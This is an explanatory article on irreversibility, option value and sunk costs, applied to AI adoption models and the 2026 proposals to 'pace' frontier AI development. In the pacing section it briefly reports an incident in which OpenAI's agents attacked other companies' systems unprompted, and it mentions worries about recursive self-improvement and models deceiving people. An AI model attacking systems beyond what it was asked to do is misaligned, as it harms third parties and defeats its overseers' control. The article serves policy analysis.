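# Irreversible investment, option value and sunk costs in AI policy

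## What irreversibility, option value and sunk cost mean

Economists call a step irreversible when nobody can recover its cost or reverse its effects without a large loss. They developed the theory of such steps in the 1970s to study how a government should decide whether to build on wild land, and it has since been applied to factories, mines, research programmes and environmental rules. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy now use it too, because many AI decisions are irreversible in this sense. A company that builds a data centre cannot resell the building and its chips for what it paid. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Delaying a release for six months is mostly reversible, because the developer can still publish later.

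Anyone considering a costly step that cannot be undone has to decide whether to take it now, later or never. The usual advice is to demand more of such a step than of a reversible one. Once much money has gone into a project, the decision is whether to continue, and the usual advice is to disregard what has already been spent. The two pieces of advice can seem contradictory, because the first gives extra weight to money that cannot be recovered and the second gives it none.

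### Sunk costs and salvage value

A sunk cost is a cost that has already been paid and cannot be recovered. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, Pindyck (2005) gives product development, a specialised factory and advertising as examples. He distinguishes sunk costs from fixed costs, which even textbooks confuse with them. A fixed cost, such as the salaries of a firm's top executives, does not vary with output, but it ends when the firm shuts down.

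Under uncertainty, the difference between a sunk cost and an avoidable one is large enough to change decisions. Pindyck imagines a firm that may enter a market for two periods, knowing that demand in the second will either double or vanish. If entry requires a single payment at the start, the firm will pay up to 33.3 units, or 16.7 per period. If entry requires a charge in each period that the firm can avoid by closing, it will pay up to 22.2 per period. The firm accepts the higher charge because it won't have to pay it in the second period if demand vanishes.

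The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with something because of past spending, even though stopping would be better given the future costs and benefits. Psychologists have reported this in experiments.

How much of an outlay is sunk depends on the asset's salvage value, which is what it would fetch if its owner abandoned its present use. Pindyck warns that an outlay can be sunk even when the owner can find a buyer. The owner of a $1 billion steel mill will want to sell when the price of steel has fallen, but the mill is then worth little to other steel companies too, so the money is largely sunk. Airlines can recover more of what they spend on planes, because they can lease them or resell them in an active second-hand market. Office equipment, trucks and computers fall in between. Firms in any industry can use them, but buyers cannot judge the quality of a used machine and offer the price of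 an average one, so even nearly new equipment sells well below its purchase price.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. It also depends on conditions when the investor sells, which they do not know when they buy.

### The value of waiting in one example

The usual test of an investment is its net present value, which is expected future benefits minus costs, both discounted to today. This test compares investing now with never investing, but often the investor can also wait and decide later. A real option is the ability, without the obligation, to take a costly step later, after learning more. Option value is the gain from being able to decide later with better information instead of committing now.

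Suppose a project costs 100 and pays off once, a year after the investor buys it. The payoff is equally likely to be 180 or 60, and the investor will learn which within a year. An investor who waits to find out can still buy the project for 100 and will receive the payoff a year after that. The discount rate is 10 percent, so the investor divides any sum by 1.1 for each year of delay.

Investing now brings an expected payoff of 120, which is worth 109.1 today. Subtracting the cost of 100 leaves a net present value of about 9. This is positive, so the investor should go ahead by the ordinary test.

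Now suppose the investor waits a year for the news. If it is good, the investor pays 100 for a payoff of 180 a year later, which is worth 163.6 at the time of the decision, a gain of 63.6. If it is bad, the payoff of 60 is worth only 54.5, so the investor keeps the money and gains nothing. With even odds, the expected gain is 31.8, or about 29 when discounted for the year of waiting. Investing now is worth about 9, so the option value is about 20.

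The 20 comes from two effects of waiting. Investing now is an even bet between a gain of 63.6 and a loss of 45.5. Waiting a year removes the chance of the loss, which is worth 22.7 on average, but delays the gain, which costs 2.9. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the general rule that one should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

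Pindyck reaches the same result by treating the lost opportunity as a cost. An investor who commits today pays 100 and gives up the chance to wait, which was worth 28.9. The full cost is 128.9 against a benefit of 109.1, so the apparent profit of 9 becomes a loss of about 20. Pindyck uses "option value" for the whole 28.9. The narrower sense, the gain of about 20 over committing now, is more convenient for policy because delay stops being worthwhile once it forfeits benefits worth that much. If investing now brought an extra benefit worth 25 today that a year's wait would forfeit, investing now would be worth 34, compared with 28.9 for waiting.

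### From wild land to factories

The theory began with conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the development of natural areas whose future value is uncertain. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often. The result holds even for risk-neutral planners.

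Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the model compactly. In each of two periods a planner either preserves a tract of land or develops it, and land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. Write B₁(0) and B₁(1) for the first-period benefits of preserving and developing. Write B₂(0,θ) and B₂(1,θ) for the second-period benefits, where θ stands for the facts that the planner will learn only when the second period begins. With E for an expected value, the two choices are worth:

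Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1,θ)]

Preserve now: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}]

The formula includes a "max" because a planner who has preserved the land can observe θ and then pick the better use. A planner who overlooks this will instead pick the use with the higher expected benefit, and will value preservation at only B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}. This figure never exceeds the correct one, since choosing case by case cannot do worse than making one choice for all cases. Fisher admits that he, like generations of cost-benefit analysts, has used this shortcut.

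Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value, while Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, called it option value. Fisher argues that it is formally the same as the option value of investment theory. The two are exactly equal when the forgetful planner would also have waited. In the numerical example, the forgetful investor would have gone ahead, so the two measures differ slightly. The environmental measure, which compares waiting for news with waiting and ignoring it, is 20.7. The investment measure, which compares waiting for news with investing today, is 19.8. The gap of 0.8 is the cost of a one-year delay to a project with a net present value of 9.

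The investment version came from finance. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived an explicit rule for when to invest in an irreversible project whose value keeps changing. The motivating example in their 1982 working paper, a canal through Everglades National Park, again involved wild land. Building the canal would damage the ecology beyond repair, but a government that waits can still build it the next year. The government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the lost recreation, by some margin.

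McDonald and Siegel used the mathematics of call options to find the margin. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and an investment opportunity likewise gives a firm the right to pay a fixed cost for an asset of fluctuating value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this analogy into a general theory of investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994).

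### How much more than its cost a project must be worth

Let V be the present value of a project's benefits if the investor goes ahead today, and let I be its irrecoverable cost. V moves at random, by percentage steps up and down. The investor chooses a level V* and invests the first time that V reaches it, gaining V* − I. Nobody knows when that will be, or in some cases whether it will happen at all. McDonald and Siegel show that one dollar due at that moment is worth (V/V*)^b today, where b is a number greater than one. The opportunity to invest is therefore worth

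(V* − I) · (V/V*)^b.

A higher V* makes the eventual gain larger and also pushes it further off. The level that makes the whole expression as large as possible is

V* = I · b/(b − 1).

Since b/(b − 1) is greater than one, the investor should wait until the project is worth more than it costs. How much more depends on b, which in turn depends on the interest rate r, the payout rate δ and the volatility σ:

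b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

The payout rate is the yearly benefit the finished project would yield, as a share of its value. The investor loses this benefit by waiting. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V, which McDonald and Siegel put at 20 percent for the stock market. The following values come from the formula with interest and payout rates of 4 percent each. The last column uses the formula for the worth of the opportunity.

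| Volatility | b | Threshold, as a multiple of cost | Worth of the opportunity when V and I are both 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 | 25 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.8 | 36 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 | 45 |

A project that costs 100 should start only once its benefits are worth 200 at 20 percent volatility, or about 373 at 40 percent. The last column shows the value of the right to undertake a project later when it only breaks even today. That right is worth between 13 and 45, although the ordinary test values the project at zero.

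Volatility raises the threshold because an investor who waits can profit from a large rise in V without being exposed to a large fall. If V collapses, the investor does not buy, so a severe collapse does no more harm than a mild one.

A higher payout rate, by contrast, lowers the threshold. With volatility at 20 percent, doubling the payout rate to 8 percent lowers the threshold from 2.0 to about 1.4 times cost. McDonald and Siegel found the same sensitivity using an interest rate of 2 percent and volatility of about 14 percent. In their calculations, a project whose value has no tendency to rise or fall must reach twice its cost. If the value tends to shrink by 5 percent a year, the threshold is 1.20 times cost, and at 25 percent a year it is 1.04. The more an investor loses by waiting, the closer the best rule comes to the ordinary test.

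These multiples rest on strong assumptions: the opportunity never expires, its cost stays the same, no rival can take it, and investors are neutral about risk or can spread it. A possible rival would make waiting riskier. McDonald and Siegel show that for risk-averse investors, greater volatility can lower the value of the opportunity if the project tends to do badly when the whole market does. Public decisions are harder still because no market sets a price on V. For the Everglades canal, V is the analysts' best guess at the gain in social welfare. The direction of each effect is therefore more reliable than any particular multiple, especially in AI policy, where analysts disagree about the size of V and sometimes about its sign.

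### The conditions for option value

Waiting has option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to reverse, information will arrive before the later decision, and the decision-maker will have the power to act on it. In the numerical example, removing any one of these conditions eliminates the gain from waiting.

| Version of the example | Invest now | Wait a year | Gain from waiting |
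|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.1 | 28.9 | 19.8 |
| No uncertainty: the payoff is 120 for certain | 9.1 | 8.3 | −0.8 |
| Reversible: after bad news the seller takes the project back for 110 | 31.8 | 28.9 | −2.9 |
| No news arrives during the year | 9.1 | 8.3 | −0.8 |
| No power to act: a contract obliges the investor to buy next year | 9.1 | 8.3 | −0.8 |

Uncertainty makes waiting valuable only if the news could change the decision. Suppose the two possible payoffs were 130 and 110. The average is still 120, but even the lower payoff covers the cost with interest. No news could then make the investor regret going ahead, so a year's delay would only lose 0.8.

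Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. If the owner could sell the project for 80 after bad news, instead of keeping a payoff of 60, investing now would be worth 18.2 and the gain from waiting would fall to 10.7. The OECD points out in its treatment of cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a public policy can be as irreversible as the benefits it protects, for example when a rule forces firms to buy equipment that has only one use.

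The last two conditions depend on each other. According to Fisher, postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker will learn something, and the information has value only because the decision-maker is still free to use it. A government that delays a decision without funding any research, or that will lose its authority before the results come in, accepts the drawbacks of delay and gains little from it.

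Waiting does not always provide information. In Pindyck's example, an oil company that wants to know next year's price only has to wait a year and look in the newspaper, which is learning by waiting. But a firm with a research programme that nobody else is pursuing can find out whether the idea works only by spending money on it. This is learning by doing, in which information arrives only when someone builds or uses the technology, and it is a reason to start early. Pindyck also describes a case between the two, in which each firm hopes to learn from the others' experience, so nobody invests.

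Economists and mathematicians are still developing models in which investors learn from their own actions. *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2026) models an investor who buys a company in stages and learns more of its hidden history with each purchase. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models firms adopting AI and adds a limited trial to the usual choice between acting and waiting. The trial is worth its cost when it shows the firm enough things it would not learn by waiting.

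Even when news will arrive regardless of what anyone does, expecting it is not always a reason for caution. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision problems that begin with the same uncertainty and differ only in how much the decision-maker will learn before the second choice. If the first step is all or nothing and final, the prospect of learning more never makes that step more attractive, because later news can only add to the value of waiting and cannot change the value of a final step. Epstein found a similar result for a planner who can pave any share of a stretch of farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land the planner should pave at first.

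The result can reverse when the first step only narrows later choices. In Epstein's savings model, a person divides wealth over three periods and cannot recover money spent in the first. If they expect to learn more about the return on later savings, they have a reason to save more now, so that they can invest more if the return proves good. But better information also improves their prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its worth to someone as they grow richer. The person saves more if this measure is below one and spends more if it is above one. In the second case, expecting better information leads them to take more of the irreversible step.

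Epstein's general condition concerns the marginal value of the first choice, meaning how much one more unit adds to later prospects. Better information calls for a larger first choice if this marginal value is a convex function of later beliefs, so that a wider spread of possible beliefs raises its average, and a smaller first choice if the function is concave. If it is neither, the effect depends on the particular information. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that the cautious result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are unwilling enough to shift consumption between periods.

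AI policy involves both kinds of decision. Publishing a model's weights is close to all or nothing, so the prospect of learning more can only strengthen the case for holding off, as long as the learning does not require publication. How much computing capacity to build this year is a matter of degree, and Epstein's work gives no general presumption for or against holding back.

### Costs already paid and costs about to be paid

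The advice to respect irreversibility applies before money is spent, and the advice to ignore sunk costs applies to the same money afterwards. Before paying the 100, the investor in the example can still keep the money and wait, so the decision should count both the 100 and the value of being able to wait. After the payment, no choice can recover either, so later decisions should ignore both. Pindyck accordingly treats past sunk costs as essentially irrelevant to a firm's ongoing decisions and prospective sunk costs as highly relevant.

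Suppose the investor has paid the 100, the news is bad, and the project is now worth 60 to them. They should sell if someone offers 70 but not if someone offers 50. The 100 was central to the decision to invest, but it has no bearing on whether to sell.

Most large projects are paid for in stages, so partway through, some of the cost has been spent and some has not. Suppose a builder has spent 70 on a project with a total cost of 100 when it becomes clear that the finished project will be worth only 60. The half-built site would sell for 10. Finishing costs another 30 and leaves the builder with 30, while stopping leaves 10, so the builder should finish, even though the project as a whole loses money. If the finished project would be worth only 35, finishing would leave 5 and the builder should stop. The 70 doesn't affect either decision because it is spent whether or not the builder finishes.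 The remaining 30 does matter, and since the builder won't be able to recover it either, spending it calls for as much care as the original outlay. If decisive news is a few months away and the site won't deteriorate in the meantime, the best course may be to halt work and wait.

Abandoning a project can be irreversible too. McDonald and Siegel point out that their formula also covers scrapping, with the scrap value as the benefit and the value of the going project as the cost. The owner should wait to scrap the project until its scrap value exceeds its value as a going project by a margin, because a scrapped project cannot regain its value if the market recovers. The owner waits because of what the project may yet be worth, which would be just as good a reason if the project had been a gift. This is therefore not the sunk-cost fallacy, though it may look like it to an outsider.

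Planners will start too many projects if they overlook the value of waiting and finish too many if they count past spending, so the two mistakes compound each other. They can avoid both by comparing only future costs and benefits. Pindyck took this approach in a study of investments whose final cost is uncertain. He derived a single decision rule and applied it to decisions about whether to start or continue building nuclear power plants in the 1980s.

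## The case for delaying steps that cannot be undone

Some economists and AI researchers apply this theory to AI. They argue that AI may do irreversible harm, and that people are still learning how likely such harm is. A society that goes slowly gives up some benefits today but keeps its choices open until it knows more. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of chatbots in secondary schools. Once schools rely on them, it may be impossible to remove them, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

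Some supporters of this view favour slowing the spread of AI now. Others, including many employees of the companies that build the most capable models, have asked only for the means to slow its development later.

### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman asked whether slowing a promising technology could ever make economic sense. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one. In the simplest version, a sector produces O a year with the old technology and N with the new one. O grows at rate gₒ, and N grows faster, at rate gₙ.

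The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Their examples are disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will come. If one is coming, it arrives at random, with a chance of λ per year. From then on, every sector still using the technology suffers damage of d times N each year, where d varies by sector. Damage rises with N because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

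Sectors that are using the new technology when disaster strikes would return to the old one if they could, but each has a probability η of being stuck with the new one for good.

A planner decides which sectors use the new technology and learns as time passes. Let p be the planner's current probability that a disaster is coming. Every year without one is mildly good news, so p falls, at a rate of λp(1 − p) per year. At each moment the planner should use the new technology in a sector only if

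N − O > pλη · [O/(r − gₒ) + (d − 1)N/(r − gₙ)],

where r is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year. On the right, pλη is the chance that disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The brackets contain what the sector would then lose: all future output from the old technology, plus all future damage in excess of what the new technology produces.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set gₒ at 2 percent and r at 4 percent. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser misuse as well. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 5 percent. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times output, and both technologies start at the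 same quality. They try 2.6 and 3.8 percent for gₙ, derived from a 2023 forecast of how much AI and other automation will add to American growth.

They find that full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster-growing one. The shares below come from their formula with these parameters.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors using the new technology, if it grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using it, if it grows 3.8% a year |
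|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In year 30 with the slower-growing technology, a sector that would produce 100 with the old technology would produce about 120 with the new one, a gain of 20. The chance of disaster striking that year and trapping the sector is 0.13 percent, but the loss would last forever. If damage is twice output, the loss has a present value of about 13,600, so the expected loss is 18. This is less than the gain, so the sector should adopt. If damage is three times output, the expected loss is 29, so the sector should wait.

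Adoption is gradual because the least dangerous sectors meet the planner's condition first. It speeds up later because the damage the planner can accept is roughly inversely proportional to p. Once p is low, it falls by almost 5 percent a year, so the acceptable damage grows by about 5 percent a year, compounded. The widening quality gap speeds adoption further. This acceleration depends on sectors differing mainly in how much damage they risk. If they differ instead in how much they gain from the new technology, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

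The two technologies start out equally good, so switching brings no benefit at first. This accounts for part of the early delay, independently of learning. With p at 20 percent, even the least dangerous sector should wait until the new technology is 25 percent better than the old. A technology that began with a large advantage would spread sooner. Halving the initial probability to 10 percent has less effect than one might expect, bringing full adoption of the slower-growing technology forward from 43 years to about 32.

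Building the Everglades canal is irreversible, whereas the planner here can abandon the new technology at any time before a disaster. Its use becomes irreversible only in the sectors that a disaster catches, so each year of use is a separate gamble, and the odds improve with time.

All of this learning comes from waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner learns about harms equally fast whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that learning comes from use, which weakens the case for delay.

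### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman show that a faster-growing technology can warrant slower adoption when damage is large and scales with productivity, even though each year of delay forfeits more. Their formula divides future net damage by r − gₙ, the gap between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate. In the example, this gap is 1.4 percentage points for the slower technology and 0.2 for the faster one, so the same damage today counts seven times as much for the faster one. Its benefits also stretch further into the future, so losing the first few years matters less. As gₙ approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

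This effect takes time to dominate because a faster-growing technology also becomes useful sooner. In the table, the faster-growing technology is slightly ahead at year 20 but later falls far behind.

The result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 5 percent instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, the formula gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and about 32 for the faster one, which is now fully adopted first. Both still take decades, so the argument for gradual adoption is more robust than the more surprising claim about growth.

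The size of the damage also matters. If a disaster would destroy less than the technology produces, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption. Gradual adoption is still best in this case, and any chance that the damage will be large lengthens the delay. Much of the disagreement over this model is therefore about whether AI could do harm that exceeds its benefits.

Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by supposing that a firm counts only the square root of the damage multiple, so a firm causing damage of four times output acts as if the damage were twice output. Full adoption then comes after about 31 years instead of 43, or 40 instead of 59. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, because a use such as spreading disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy and still profitable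 for the platforms.

A tax on using the technology can correct the pace of adoption if the government can set a different rate for each sector. A uniform tax delays everyone but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a rule that lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and bars the most dangerous ones from adopting until a set date. They prove that some version of this rule always improves on leaving firms alone, and they see a similar approach in the European Union's AI Act, which puts heavier duties on high-risk uses.

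They call their paper a first attempt and list several ways it could mislead. The parameter values are highly uncertain. Early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, which would favour trying it in a few sectors first. If regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best. The only bad news in the model is a disaster, so the planner keeps growing more optimistic until one strikes. In practice, a serious incident short of disaster may make people more pessimistic, and by the same formula some sectors should then stop using the technology.

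Naudé and Gries (2022) treat developing general AI, a system that could match people across most tasks, as an irreversible investment by a single decision-maker. This makes the problem similar to the one in McDonald and Siegel's investment theory. Like Acemoglu and Lensman's planner, a single decision-maker does not have to worry that a rival will go ahead while they wait.

### Paying now for the ability to slow later

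In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner can delay the use of a new technology but cannot change how fast it improves. The companies that build the most capable AI models can also influence how fast AI improves, and in the summer of 2026 some of them began to ask for a way to slow that progress together.

In June the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They report that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They see these changes as steps towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, and warn that it could increase the risk of people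 losing control of AI.

Favaro and Clark argue that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The extra time would let social institutions catch up, as well as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic does not offer to stop by itself, and they write that a pause by one company could start immediately but would mostly change who is in the lead. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the means of verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

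Favaro and Clark explain that this would be hard because several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its inputs have many other uses. A company that carried on in secret could take the lead. Governments have verified arms agreements before, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they needed decades to build the infrastructure and the trust, and Favaro and Clark do not think there will be that much time with AI. The institute has promised to study the problem and help build the necessary systems.

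OpenAI made a similar request the following week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when one was needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. The signers write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They do not specify the tools or ask anyone to slow down yet.

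The statement does not mention verification, but some signers do in their comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants "credible, verifiable international coordination", starting with more openness about training runs at home. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that, according to experts, the companies want a neutral, government-backed body to confirm that a slowdown is happening and to hold them all to the same rules.

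A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of publication has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 are from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

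The signers are thus a small minority of employees, though an unusually senior one. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatures are good evidence that people close to the technology think they may need to slow down, but not that a slowdown would work.

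The signers propose to buy what investment theory calls a real option. In the earlier example, the investment was worth 8.3 to someone bound by contract to buy next year and 28.9 to someone free to refuse. A clause allowing the bound investor to withdraw is therefore worth about 21, even though there is an even chance they will never use it. If the chance of bad news were only 10 percent, the clause would still be worth about 4.

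The signers see their companies as similarly bound, but by competition instead of a contract. Getting out would require diplomacy, research on monitoring and some loss of secrecy. Progress would be delayed only if the companies later chose to slow down, so people who disagree about whether AI is moving too fast can support the same request. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

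Within two months, one prominent signer wanted to start using the option. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. His second is an incident disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems without being asked to. He would let training continue, but he wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

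Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers would have had little to study. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. With current models, he believes, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. In option terms, he claims that delay would now bring information. His argument also implies that building more capable models made this research possible.

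### Whether anyone could use the option

An option is worth less if its holder may be unable to exercise it. If a court would uphold the investor's withdrawal clause only one time in four, the clause would be worth about 5 instead of 21, and if no court would uphold it, the clause would be worth nothing. The value of a means of pacing AI similarly depends on whether rivals comply, whether inspectors detect those that do not, and whether governments are willing to act.

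Critics doubt that the signers have anything so definite in mind. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports developing ways to pace AI but complains that nobody knows what the term means or how to put it into effect. He points out that defending any particular mechanism is much harder than favouring pacing in general, since many of the mechanisms are flawed. Even one of the signers, Lauren Deason of Meta, asks for much more clarity about what the ability to pace would involve.

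Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks the signers want the wrong option. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he welcomes the statement as progress but argues that security measures and oversight will be futile once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agrees with that wording but thinks far fewer people would have signed a statement that used the word "stop".

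The signers reply that nobody can use the option today because nobody has built it. In the comments that akrolsmir preserved, Dawn Song of Meta accepts that pacing is an extreme measure that may never be needed and could do more harm than good if badly designed. She therefore argues that people must research, test and build the tools before a crisis, because they will not be able to invent them safely during one. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult, but signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to a sudden reaction. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power, and thinks that a mechanism invented in a crisis is sure to be bad.

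This is a good answer to the objection that the option does not exist yet, but it does not show that anyone can build it in time. Wolfe reports that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, plausible within two years, while Favaro and Clark's examples of successful verification took decades. If the tools arrive too late, the money spent on them will be wasted.

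Several proposals are meant to shorten that time by starting with something smaller than a treaty. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check the company's safety practices. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much of their compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers, with independent auditors checking the figures. He argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such audits, because a company could otherwise evade it by using chips that nobody monitors. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible.

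Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States could slow its own AI companies first and seek an international agreement afterwards. They expect this would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The value of starting alone depends on Chinese companies slowing as expected.

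Audits and inspections can reveal that a company has exceeded a limit, but someone must first set the limit and decide when it applies. Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. *Pacing the Frontier* leaves all three open, which helped its signers agree but means that much of what an option to pause requires is not yet in place.

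## The case for going ahead: learning from use and the cost of waiting

Delay makes sense when it brings useful information without doing too much harm. One argument against slowing AI is that people discover a technology's harms mainly by using it, so waiting may teach them little. Another is that sufficiently capable AI could save people who will otherwise die during the delay.

### Learning about harms from use

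Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies much the same problem as Acemoglu and Lensman, whose planner adopts a promising technology gradually because it may prove harmful. His model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses the share x of the economy that uses AI. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and each unit then also causes damage d, which exceeds b.

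The damage may go unnoticed at first. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, the same x as the share of the economy using it. Full adoption therefore reveals the truth for certain, and no adoption reveals nothing. If no harm comes to light, the planner lowers the probability of harm from μ to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

This assumption about x separates Gans from Acemoglu and Lensman. Their planner finds out with a fixed probability, λ in his notation, regardless of how many people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" because researchers could do it without putting AI on the market. In both models, the absence of bad news counts as good news, and adoption can be irreversible.

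Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage if AI is harmful is 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 25 percent. Now suppose that probability is 35 percent and adoption is reversible. Adopting fully loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but it shows whether AI is harmful. If it is, the planner abandons it. There is a 65 percent chance that it isn't, in which case the planner gains 1 in the second period, worth 0.9 today. The expected gain of about 0.59 exceeds the loss, so even this pessimistic planner should adopt AI everywhere to find out whether it is harmful.

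If δ is the weight on the second period, full reversible adoption is worthwhile whenever μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 39 percent here. (The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) The table shows the best share of the economy to adopt AI in the first period, calculated from those payoffs. For lab learning, λ is one half.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
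|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lab learning never speeds up adoption. The results arrive whether or not anyone adopts AI, so if adoption is irreversible, a planner who sees a 20 percent probability of harm does best to wait for them. Learning from use speeds up adoption when the planner can reverse it. When the planner cannot, discovering harm is less useful, because every sector that has adopted AI is stuck with it. An optimistic planner then holds back somewhat, while a mildly pessimistic one tries AI in part of the economy. The range of beliefs that justify this partial trial is narrower than Gans's formula suggests. With these numbers, a trial is justified under the formula up to a 33 percent probability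 of harm, but above about 29 percent a trial does worse on average than never adopting AI.

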